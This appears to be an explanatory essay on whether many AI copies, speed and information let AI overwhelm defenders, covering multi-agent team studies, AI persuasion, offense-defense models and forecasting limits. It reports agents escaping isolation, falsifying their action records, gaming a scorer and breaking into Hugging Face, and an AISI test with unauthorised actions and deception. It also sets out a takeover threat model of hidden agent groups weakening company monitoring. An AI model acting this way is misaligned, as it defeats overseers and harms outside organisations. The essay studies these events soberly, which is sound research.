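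Larger teams also had less room to think. Kim and colleagues counted the turns in which agents reasoned or replied, and fitted this formula to the averages for teams of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent actually took 7.2 turns on average, or about 670 tokens per turn. By the formula, four agents would take about 36 turns, with about 130 tokens per turn. Ten agents would take about 157 turns, with about 31 tokens, or two dozen words, per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed budget, using more than three or four agents leaves each with too few tokens to reason well.

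That limit is probably less firm than it sounds. The formula comes from teams of at most four agents, and in a separate test with up to nine, one of the two models kept improving until the team had seven. The experiment also kept the budget fixed, but someone who can pay for more computing can give each new agent its own budget, as the companies that run tens of thousands of agents presumably do.

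A team rarely helped when a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further pairings of a model with a test. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes it as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several, not a universal law. The rule suggests that better models gain less from teamwork on a given task, though people may then give them harder tasks on which a team helps again.

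Mixing different models, which might help a team avoid shared mistakes, gave little benefit when Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

### Larger teams and withheld information

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that large teams become inefficient, but the turning point came at about twice the team size. Their evidence is weaker, because a team that uses few tokens per agent hasn't necessarily built good software.

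A likely reason for the rise is that the number of possible pairs among n agents is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 28 for eight agents, 496 for 32 and 499,500 for a thousand. If all messages go through a coordinator instead, a thousand agents need only a thousand links. Wu and colleagues built a team on this principle and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code. It completed slightly more of the required features (85.7 per cent against 82.0) but took about a third longer.

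Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. Sumner's 64 agents translated a whole program, but they had about a million automatic checks to catch their mistakes.

Agents may also fail to share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of agents that were told to earn as much as possible for the group. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled for lack of skill. Developers can therefore probably fix the failure to share.

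### How 1,200 agents found each other

The Hugging Face incident involved far more agents than any of these experiments. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

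In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't retrieve the flag through the specified flaw in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks.

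On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 each. Agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them, and some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

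About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore a good example of both the strengths and the weaknesses of copies.

Within hours, the group worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. The agents could then have submitted their flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't included that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. Copies reading the same paper could easily have made the same mistake independently. Agents then made the problem worse by using the message board to pass the false belief on to newcomers along with their discoveries.

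### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser.

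The agents worked on several ways to fool the scorer at once. Some built software, some tested it, and others recruited volunteers or kept shared tools running. They developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent, so another agent announced that it would replace the file, allowed time for objections and then replaced it. The owner later returned and thanked it.

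Agents working together obtained results that a single agent couldn't have. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next. Some agents volunteered to submit their answers in a way that would send information back to the others, even though this could make them fail their own tasks. One such experiment, with help from about half a dozen other agents, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

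Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One told a reluctant volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. A human organiser would struggle to find many people for such work. A group of copies can more easily sacrifice a member, because it loses one run out of hundreds and keeps what that run discovered.

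The agents also shared discoveries freely and didn't seem to leave the work to others. The researchers found the opposite with o3. The difference may be that these agents were all trying to get past the same scorer. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate, but the investigators didn't check whether this was the cause.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, even over a long run. For example, the group built solvable versions of many of the impossible programs, although the investigators never saw it get the test to use them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how hard these results were to achieve. Nobody has compared the group with one agent working for a thousand times as long, so we can't tell from the incident how close 1,200 copies came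 to doing 1,200 times as much.

### Duplicated work and conflicts

Much of the effort was wasted. The agents had started another message board five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. By the evening of 9 July, a list of the main board's top-level entries was 14 megabytes long, far too long to read every time. One agent responded by creating a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Another invented the same thing about five hours later, and this time the idea spread.

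The rules also worked only some of the time. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. In another case, an agent asked everyone to wait, but someone overwrote shared work anyway. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages with a code that proved who had sent them, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

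Mistakes could spread quickly too. Agents noticed that their computers sometimes restarted, and they tried to predict the next restart. After two waves of restarts, one agent saw a pattern and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The next wave came much later than that agent had predicted.

This overhead probably didn't stop the group from growing, because each agent had its own token budget. Most of the agents' records were very long, often many millions of tokens, while Kim and colleagues' teams shared 4,800. An agent could waste thousands of tokens on confusion and still have plenty left for work.

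### The attack and how it ended

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn from its data how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to get private data from the company's servers. Another agent repeated this and shared the result, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper access, which the others used to spread through the company's systems.

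Only a few agents made the crucial discoveries, but the others could use each one almost immediately. We would expect this from the three-stage calculation. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. About 700 took part in total.

The investigators had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

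Activity fell sharply at about 1:30 am UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think something outside the group shut the agents down before their budgets ran out. The attack had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

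Having hundreds of members gave the group little protection, because its agents all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and a single event could stop many of them at once. Copies spread across thousands of hijacked computers would be much harder to stop.

Wijk and colleagues warn that the account may make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The investigators had about 1,300 records to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The copies made errors and often took the side of the agents they were reading about, and they produced over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check closely. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the stories about particular agents.

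### How serious a warning was it?

Cotra considers the incident a major warning. In her personal view, it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit the tests that graded it. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together for days, risking their own success for the group and trying to hide how they had cheated.

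She thinks that within six months, advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group might weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company gave more and more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the company's development of future systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems, which the group could use to seize power. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to keep a hidden group running.

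One objection is that the incident depended on faulty isolation. OpenAI could have cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, and each would then have worked on its task alone. This is a good reason to expect that better-designed tests can prevent a repeat. It is less reassuring about agents at work, because companies connect them to the internet and to shared tools to make them useful.

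The impossible tasks also made cheating more likely. An agent that could solve its task had much less reason to look for a way around it, and most of the agents that started looking had impossible tasks. But people also set impossible tasks by accident outside tests. For example, a manager might ask an agent to fix software that the agent has no permission to change.

Critics can also point to the agents' narrow aim, which was to pass a test. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Several gave up their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. One comment on Cotra's argument suggests that "rogue" is the wrong word for a system that is simply trying very hard to complete its task.

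Despite their narrow aim, the agents harmed an outsider by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with running the test. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting login details or computing resources. This fits Bostrom's argument about shared intermediate goals.

The strongest reason to doubt Cotra's estimate is that in five days the agents never found a general way past a scorer that was simpler than they thought. A hidden group would have to deceive people who could investigate, change their defences and switch off the computers. Nobody knows how much harder that would be, so "more than half of the way" can't be a measurement. Her concern about the first step has better support, because the agents organised themselves for days inside a company that meant to keep them apart.

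## Does acting on many fronts at once overwhelm the defenders?

Acting on many fronts at once helps an attacker most when one success is enough and the defenders need time to respond. It helps much less when the defenders can beat a divided force one part at a time, or when every front depends on the same scarce resource, such as people's attention.

### A hundred attempts before anyone responds

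Suppose a hacker keeps trying to break into a company. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the company notices with probability d and shuts the hacker out for good. Either the first attempt works, or it fails unnoticed and the hacker is back at the start, so the overall chance of success P satisfies

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = p/(p + d − pd)

If p is 1 per cent and d is 5 per cent, P is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17 per cent. Patience doesn't help, because the campaign ends in success or failure after about 17 attempts on average.

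Suppose a hundred copies of an AI each make one attempt before the company can respond. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one copy gets in is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The company will almost certainly notice something, but it may not be able to respond before a copy gets in.

A single fast copy can do the same. If the company takes an hour to respond, a copy that makes an attempt every 36 seconds can make a hundred attempts. If the company responds in half an hour, the copy can make only 50, and its chance of success falls to about 40 per cent. Speed and numbers are interchangeable here because both increase the number of attempts that fit into the company's response time. A small increase in that number makes little difference, though. If the company responded after every ten attempts instead of every one, the hacker's overall chance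 would rise only from 17 to 21 per cent.

These figures hold only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is probably below 63 per cent. The calculation also counts any break-in as a success. That is reasonable for a thief who can copy a file in seconds, but a spy who needs to stay inside for months gains little from a break-in that sets off alarms.

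The 17 per cent also depends on one detection ending the whole campaign. If the hacker tries a hundred separate companies that never warn each other, going through them one at a time gives the same 63 per cent as attacking them all at once. If the companies share warnings quickly, the hacker can no longer get 63 per cent by attacking them one at a time.

### When dividing a force weakens it

In a physical fight, opening more fronts can make a winning side lose. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how the size of each force affects the result of a battle. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let α and β measure how quickly one fighter on each side can put enemies out of action.

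Under Lanchester's linear law, αA − βB stays the same throughout a battle in which fighters can meet only one against one, as in a narrow pass. If ten fighters meet six equally good ones this way, the ten win with four left.

If everyone can aim at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB, dB/dt = −αA

In that case αA² − βB² stays the same, which is Lanchester's square law. Ten fighters who meet six equally good ones now win with eight left, since √(100 − 36) = 8. The larger side does better because it has more shooters and gives each enemy less time to shoot back.

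Under the square law, twelve fighters who stay together beat ten and have between six and seven left. But if the twelve attack in two groups of six, and the ten defeat the first group before the second arrives, the ten win both fights and have about five left.

Under the square law, numbers also matter more than speed. A force outnumbered three to one has to shoot nine times as fast as its enemies to match them, compared with three times as fast under the linear law. An AI that controlled a few very fast drones could therefore still lose to many slow ones.

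Real battles fit these laws only loosely. In 1954, the analyst J. H. Engel found that the square law matched American losses on the island of Iwo Jima well, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses to compare it with. Later researchers had daily figures for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and found neither law fitted particularly well. Neither law describes hacking, because a failed break-in rarely destroys the attacker's computer. An attacker who loses nothing when an attempt fails has much less reason to keep its forces together.

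### Colonel Blotto's problem

In 1921, the mathematician Émile Borel described a different problem, now called the Colonel Blotto game. Two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game.

Suppose two commanders each split six battalions among three battlefields. A split of 2, 2 and 2 loses to 3, 3 and 0, which wins the first two battlefields. 3, 3 and 0 loses to 4, 1 and 1, which wins the first and the third. But 4, 1 and 1 loses to 2, 2 and 2. Every split loses to some other split, so a commander has to be unpredictable.

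The game becomes much harder for a defender if the attacker needs to win only one battlefield. An attacker with six battalions can send them all to the same battlefield, so the defender needs six at every battlefield to be safe (assuming defenders win ties). That means 18 battalions for three battlefields and 600 for a hundred.

Presidential candidates in the United States play something like the ordinary game when they divide their advertising among the states. Guarding a border or a computer network is more like the version in which the attacker needs only one gap. But Blotto's rule that a battalion can be in only one place at a time doesn't apply to software. A programmer can write a fix once and protect every computer that installs it, and an attacker can write an attack once and use it on every computer without the fix.

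### What happens when both sides grow

AI may increase the resources of both attackers and defenders at about the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that such growth often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Their first example is an army invading across a border with ten crossing points. At most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each point. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attackers concentrate at a few points, but lose two soldiers for every defender they meet. The table shows what happens when the two armies are the same size.

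| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When armies are small, the defenders leave gaps along the border, and a slightly larger attacking force can push more soldiers through them. But the border stays the same length as the armies grow, so the defenders eventually have enough troops at every point.

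Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops over many plausible beaches. With far more troops on both sides, Germany might have defended every beach, while the Allies could not have used all of their extra soldiers because Sword Beach was already congested.

They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of those is

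A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none.

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so nine are still plenty. Even if the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker who finds only 10 can expect to have one that works. The later stage therefore protects people only if defenders find almost all the flaws, and programmers keep adding new ones.

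More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to favour defenders eventually if they can cover every possible line of attack and if full cover actually works. They doubt that this holds for missile defence. Suppose A missiles attack a ship that fires D interceptors, each interceptor stops its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

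Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. No number of interceptors can form a solid wall, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might come closer, since they can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is far from certain that the defending drones would eventually gain the advantage.

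### Finding flaws and fixing them

Their software model assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In 2025, however, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws. If defenders fix only a share φ of the flaws they find, the attacker has

A × (1 − φD/N)

usable flaws. With φ at 0.26 and 100 flaws, the attacker has about 10 when both sides find 10, about 44 when both find 50, and 74 when both find all 100. The stage that favours defenders never arrives. It can arrive only if φ is above one half, because otherwise each further flaw that both sides find adds more to the attacker's stock than fixes remove.

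The 26 per cent is a rough guide at best. It measures how well organisations deal with flaws that criminals already use, some of them in old equipment that is hard to update. Web browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so their makers could benefit much sooner from AI that finds flaws than a hospital with twenty-year-old machines could.

There is little direct evidence about flaws that AI finds. In VulnCheck's count, attackers had used about the same share of the flaws found with AI's help as of all flaws, which gives no sign that AI's discoveries are especially useful to them. But the count covers only published flaws, so it would miss any that an attacker found and kept secret.

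Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would also help defenders. In the earlier example, if both sides used the same AI model and it found the same 50 flaws for each, a defender who fixed them all would leave the attacker with none instead of 25. Shared blind spots would then weaken an attacker, as they do a fleet of copies.

### Thirty targets at once

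The clearest public example of AI attacking on many fronts is the campaign that Chinese-backed hackers ran with Claude in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), their roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Their software split each break-in into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. It kept a separate record for each target, so it could work on many of them at once.

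Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the hackers divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing it. At those rates, one person could supervise about 18 to 30 break-ins at once, not counting the time spent choosing targets and building the software.

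If each target counts as a campaign, the four to six human decisions per campaign add up to 120 to 180 decisions, which a small team could easily make. In the summary published alongside its report, Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The hackers got into only a handful of the targets. Claude invented login details and sometimes presented public information as an important discovery. People had to spend time checking its claims, so each additional target added to their work.

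The number of attempts may have helped expose the hackers. They had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security tests, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Every attack on the 30 targets passed through Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic could stop them all. It could not have done this if the hackers had run a model on their own computers.

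Outside experts were sceptical. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence said AI speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but doesn't change how attack and defence basically work. He thought defenders might even gain more than attackers, because in theory they have better data.

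Anthropic is the only source for the figures, and it sells the same model to defenders. Its account is still broadly believable, partly because it includes so many failures. Its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work is harder to interpret. The full report applies the estimate to tactical work, while the summary applies it to the whole campaign, and neither explains how Anthropic measured it. Two minutes that a person spends deciding whether to go ahead may also affect the outcome more than an hour of automatic scanning.

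### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

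That rate probably wouldn't apply elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were still in a fictional test.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort to get harmful code into a public software project, which included deceiving people. So this was mostly one agent acting on several fronts, on a far smaller scale than the Hugging Face attack.

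The agents began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. This fast response was of limited use because nobody had been monitoring the runs live for the previous three days, and AISI is now introducing live monitoring. It has found no real-world harm from the runs. The software project's maintainer rejected the code, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

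### Talking to thousands of people at once

A company's copies of a model can hold thousands of conversations at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive each conversation could be. Most of their 18,978 conversations were about British policy issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

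| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate test with real money, AI persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence more for professional fundraisers.

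The AI's advantage seems to come from its speed. It replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the claims explain the drop in persuasion, each doubling in their number added about 2.6 points. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

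Earlier studies found less of a difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that AI was more or less persuasive than people overall, though results varied widely between studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Its chatbots were older and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the newer ones wrote in a single reply.

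Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Having more copies doesn't give people more time to listen. Across a whole population, the average shift is

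share of people reached × average shift in each

If 2 per cent of voters have one political conversation with an AI, the average opinion moves by about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 some months later. The median conversation in the study took 14 minutes, and participants were paid. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) calls people's willingness to have such long discussions a critical bottleneck, because nobody knows how many would choose to.

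Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But campaigns could reach far more people with ordinary methods, so the lower cost did not make chatbots a larger threat. That could change as more people talk to chatbots every day, especially if a company adjusted a popular chatbot to favour one side.

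### Making an opinion look popular

AI accounts working together could also influence people who never talk to any of them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe swarms of agents that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal and adjust what they write based on the response it gets. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand accounts that appear unconnected could make a fringe view look common, even if no single message were very convincing. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from people using AI to manage many accounts, since managing accounts requires much less of the AI.

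Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the best-known earlier campaign is a reason to be cautious about predicting them. In 2016, a Russian organisation ran many Twitter accounts, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that campaign by hand, and that AI could run one more cheaply and quickly and learn better from its failures. Even so, more posts would change little if the same 1 per cent of users saw them.

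Few experiments have tested this. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) used AI agents in place of social media users and found that many coordinated sources had no reliable advantage over fewer sources when the agents saw the same amount of content. That may not be true of people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with AI agents instructed to imitate them and found that the agents were poor at simulating how people change their minds.

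*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025 without other users knowing. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

Changing public opinion requires influencing many people, but a fraudster may need to fool only one. Suppose one employee in 500 would approve a false payment after a convincing conversation, and 5 per cent of those who refuse would warn the company. A fraudster who approached employees one at a time would have about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding before someone warned the company. One who used AI to talk to 1,000 of them at once would have about an 86 per cent chance of fooling at least one. If every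 payment also needed approval from a second employee, who was just as hard to fool and judged it independently, the chance of success with 1,000 simultaneous attempts would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

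## Does processing more information win long contests of strategy?

Processing more information helps a planner a lot over days or weeks but probably less over years, because small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is no better than a guess. But an AI could win a long contest without predicting far ahead, by changing its plans more often than its rivals or by using a small advantage repeatedly.

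### Barak and Edelman's argument

In 2022, Barak and Edelman made the case for diminishing returns. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI that has long-term goals and is far better than people at many tasks, but they doubt that it would defeat people who had AI of their own.

Their argument depends on a goal's horizon, meaning how far ahead the planner has to look. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program are short-term goals, because others can judge the result on its own merits. Increasing a company's value over ten years and taking over the world are long-term goals. Plans for such goals depend on many people's decisions, and nobody can be confident that one will work until it is complete.

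Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has AI in every job. For AI to take over, the all-AI company would have to win by a wide margin. Barak and Edelman expect its lead to be small, if it has one, because most of the benefit of AI would come from the AI engineers, which both companies have.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a strong forecaster has little advantage on easy questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, or on questions nobody can answer. The same pattern applies to how far ahead a forecast looks. Looking out of the window works quite well for predicting the next hour's weather, but a supercomputer does far better for next week's. For a particular day next year, neither can do much better than the average for the season.

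The same problem affects complicated plans. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the company could check its share every month. An AI chief executive might follow a plan like a chess engine's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only if one works through every possible reply. The directors would have to trust the AI for years without seeing any progress. Replies are much harder to predict outside games, and Barak and Edelman see almost no evidence that such plans would work there.

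Training an AI to make long plans is also difficult. Suppose it receives a reward only at the end, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. Over 1,000 steps, it would reach the reward only about 0.004 per cent of the time. Developers therefore tend to reward shorter tasks. The essay argues that a system trained this way has no reason to do badly on one task to do better on later ones.

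The Hugging Face attack is evidence against that last step, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. However, OpenAI had sometimes trained the agents to collaborate, and they were aiming for a benefit within days rather than years.

### How quickly forecasts fail

Suppose a forecaster's picture of today's weather has a small error e₀, and the error doubles every d days. After t days it has grown to

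e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, it lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/e₀) days

If errors double every two days, knowing the starting conditions ten times as accurately extends a forecast by about 6.6 days. Knowing them a thousand times as accurately extends it by 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days, and another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

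Halving the starting error in a weather forecast could realistically extend it by two days. In 1982, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that small errors in the European forecasting centre's model doubled in roughly two and a half days. He had argued in 1969 that the true limit could be stricter, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. If the first halving adds two days, the second adds one day, the third adds half a day, and so on, then no number of halvings can add more than four days in total.

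Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that reducing starting errors tenfold would extend everyday weather forecasts in the middle latitudes by up to five days, a little less than the 6.6 days from the simple formula.

### What AI has added to weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good place to measure what AI adds because meteorologists have recorded the accuracy of their forecasts for decades. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about forty years of weather records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of more than 1,300 measures. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one. The centre reported that the new model was up to 20 per cent more accurate and used about a thousand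 times less energy per forecast.

If errors double every two days, making them 20 per cent smaller extends the forecast by

2 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.64 days

or about 15 hours. AI has therefore made forecasts much cheaper and somewhat better, but it hasn't added weeks. This is what Barak and Edelman would expect.

A 2025 study by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim suggests that the limit may be further away than meteorologists thought. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast until its forecasts matched what had actually happened. The adjusted forecasts' errors were 86 per cent smaller after ten days, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30. But the researchers needed to know the later weather to find the right adjustments. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from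 cancelling out GraphCast's own faults.

Weather is also an imperfect model for a contest between people. A rival company might change course because someone has predicted its plans, whereas a forecast has no effect on a storm. This makes people harder to predict than weather if they are trying to surprise each other. But a planner with some power can make its predictions come true, just as someone who controls a thermostat can predict a room's temperature next month without knowing any physics.

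Some important things also change slowly. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 70-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because those people are already 50. An AI that planned around such trends could look much further ahead than one that needed to know who would win an election.

### Swedish chief executives

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests and later reached prominent positions. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average cognitive score was above the population average.

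| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
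| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |

The average chief executive of a large company scored higher than about 80 per cent of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88 per cent. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much. The essay argues that if quick and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. Perhaps companies could do better by hiring cleverer chief executives, but they pay them so much that they would probably have found this out already.

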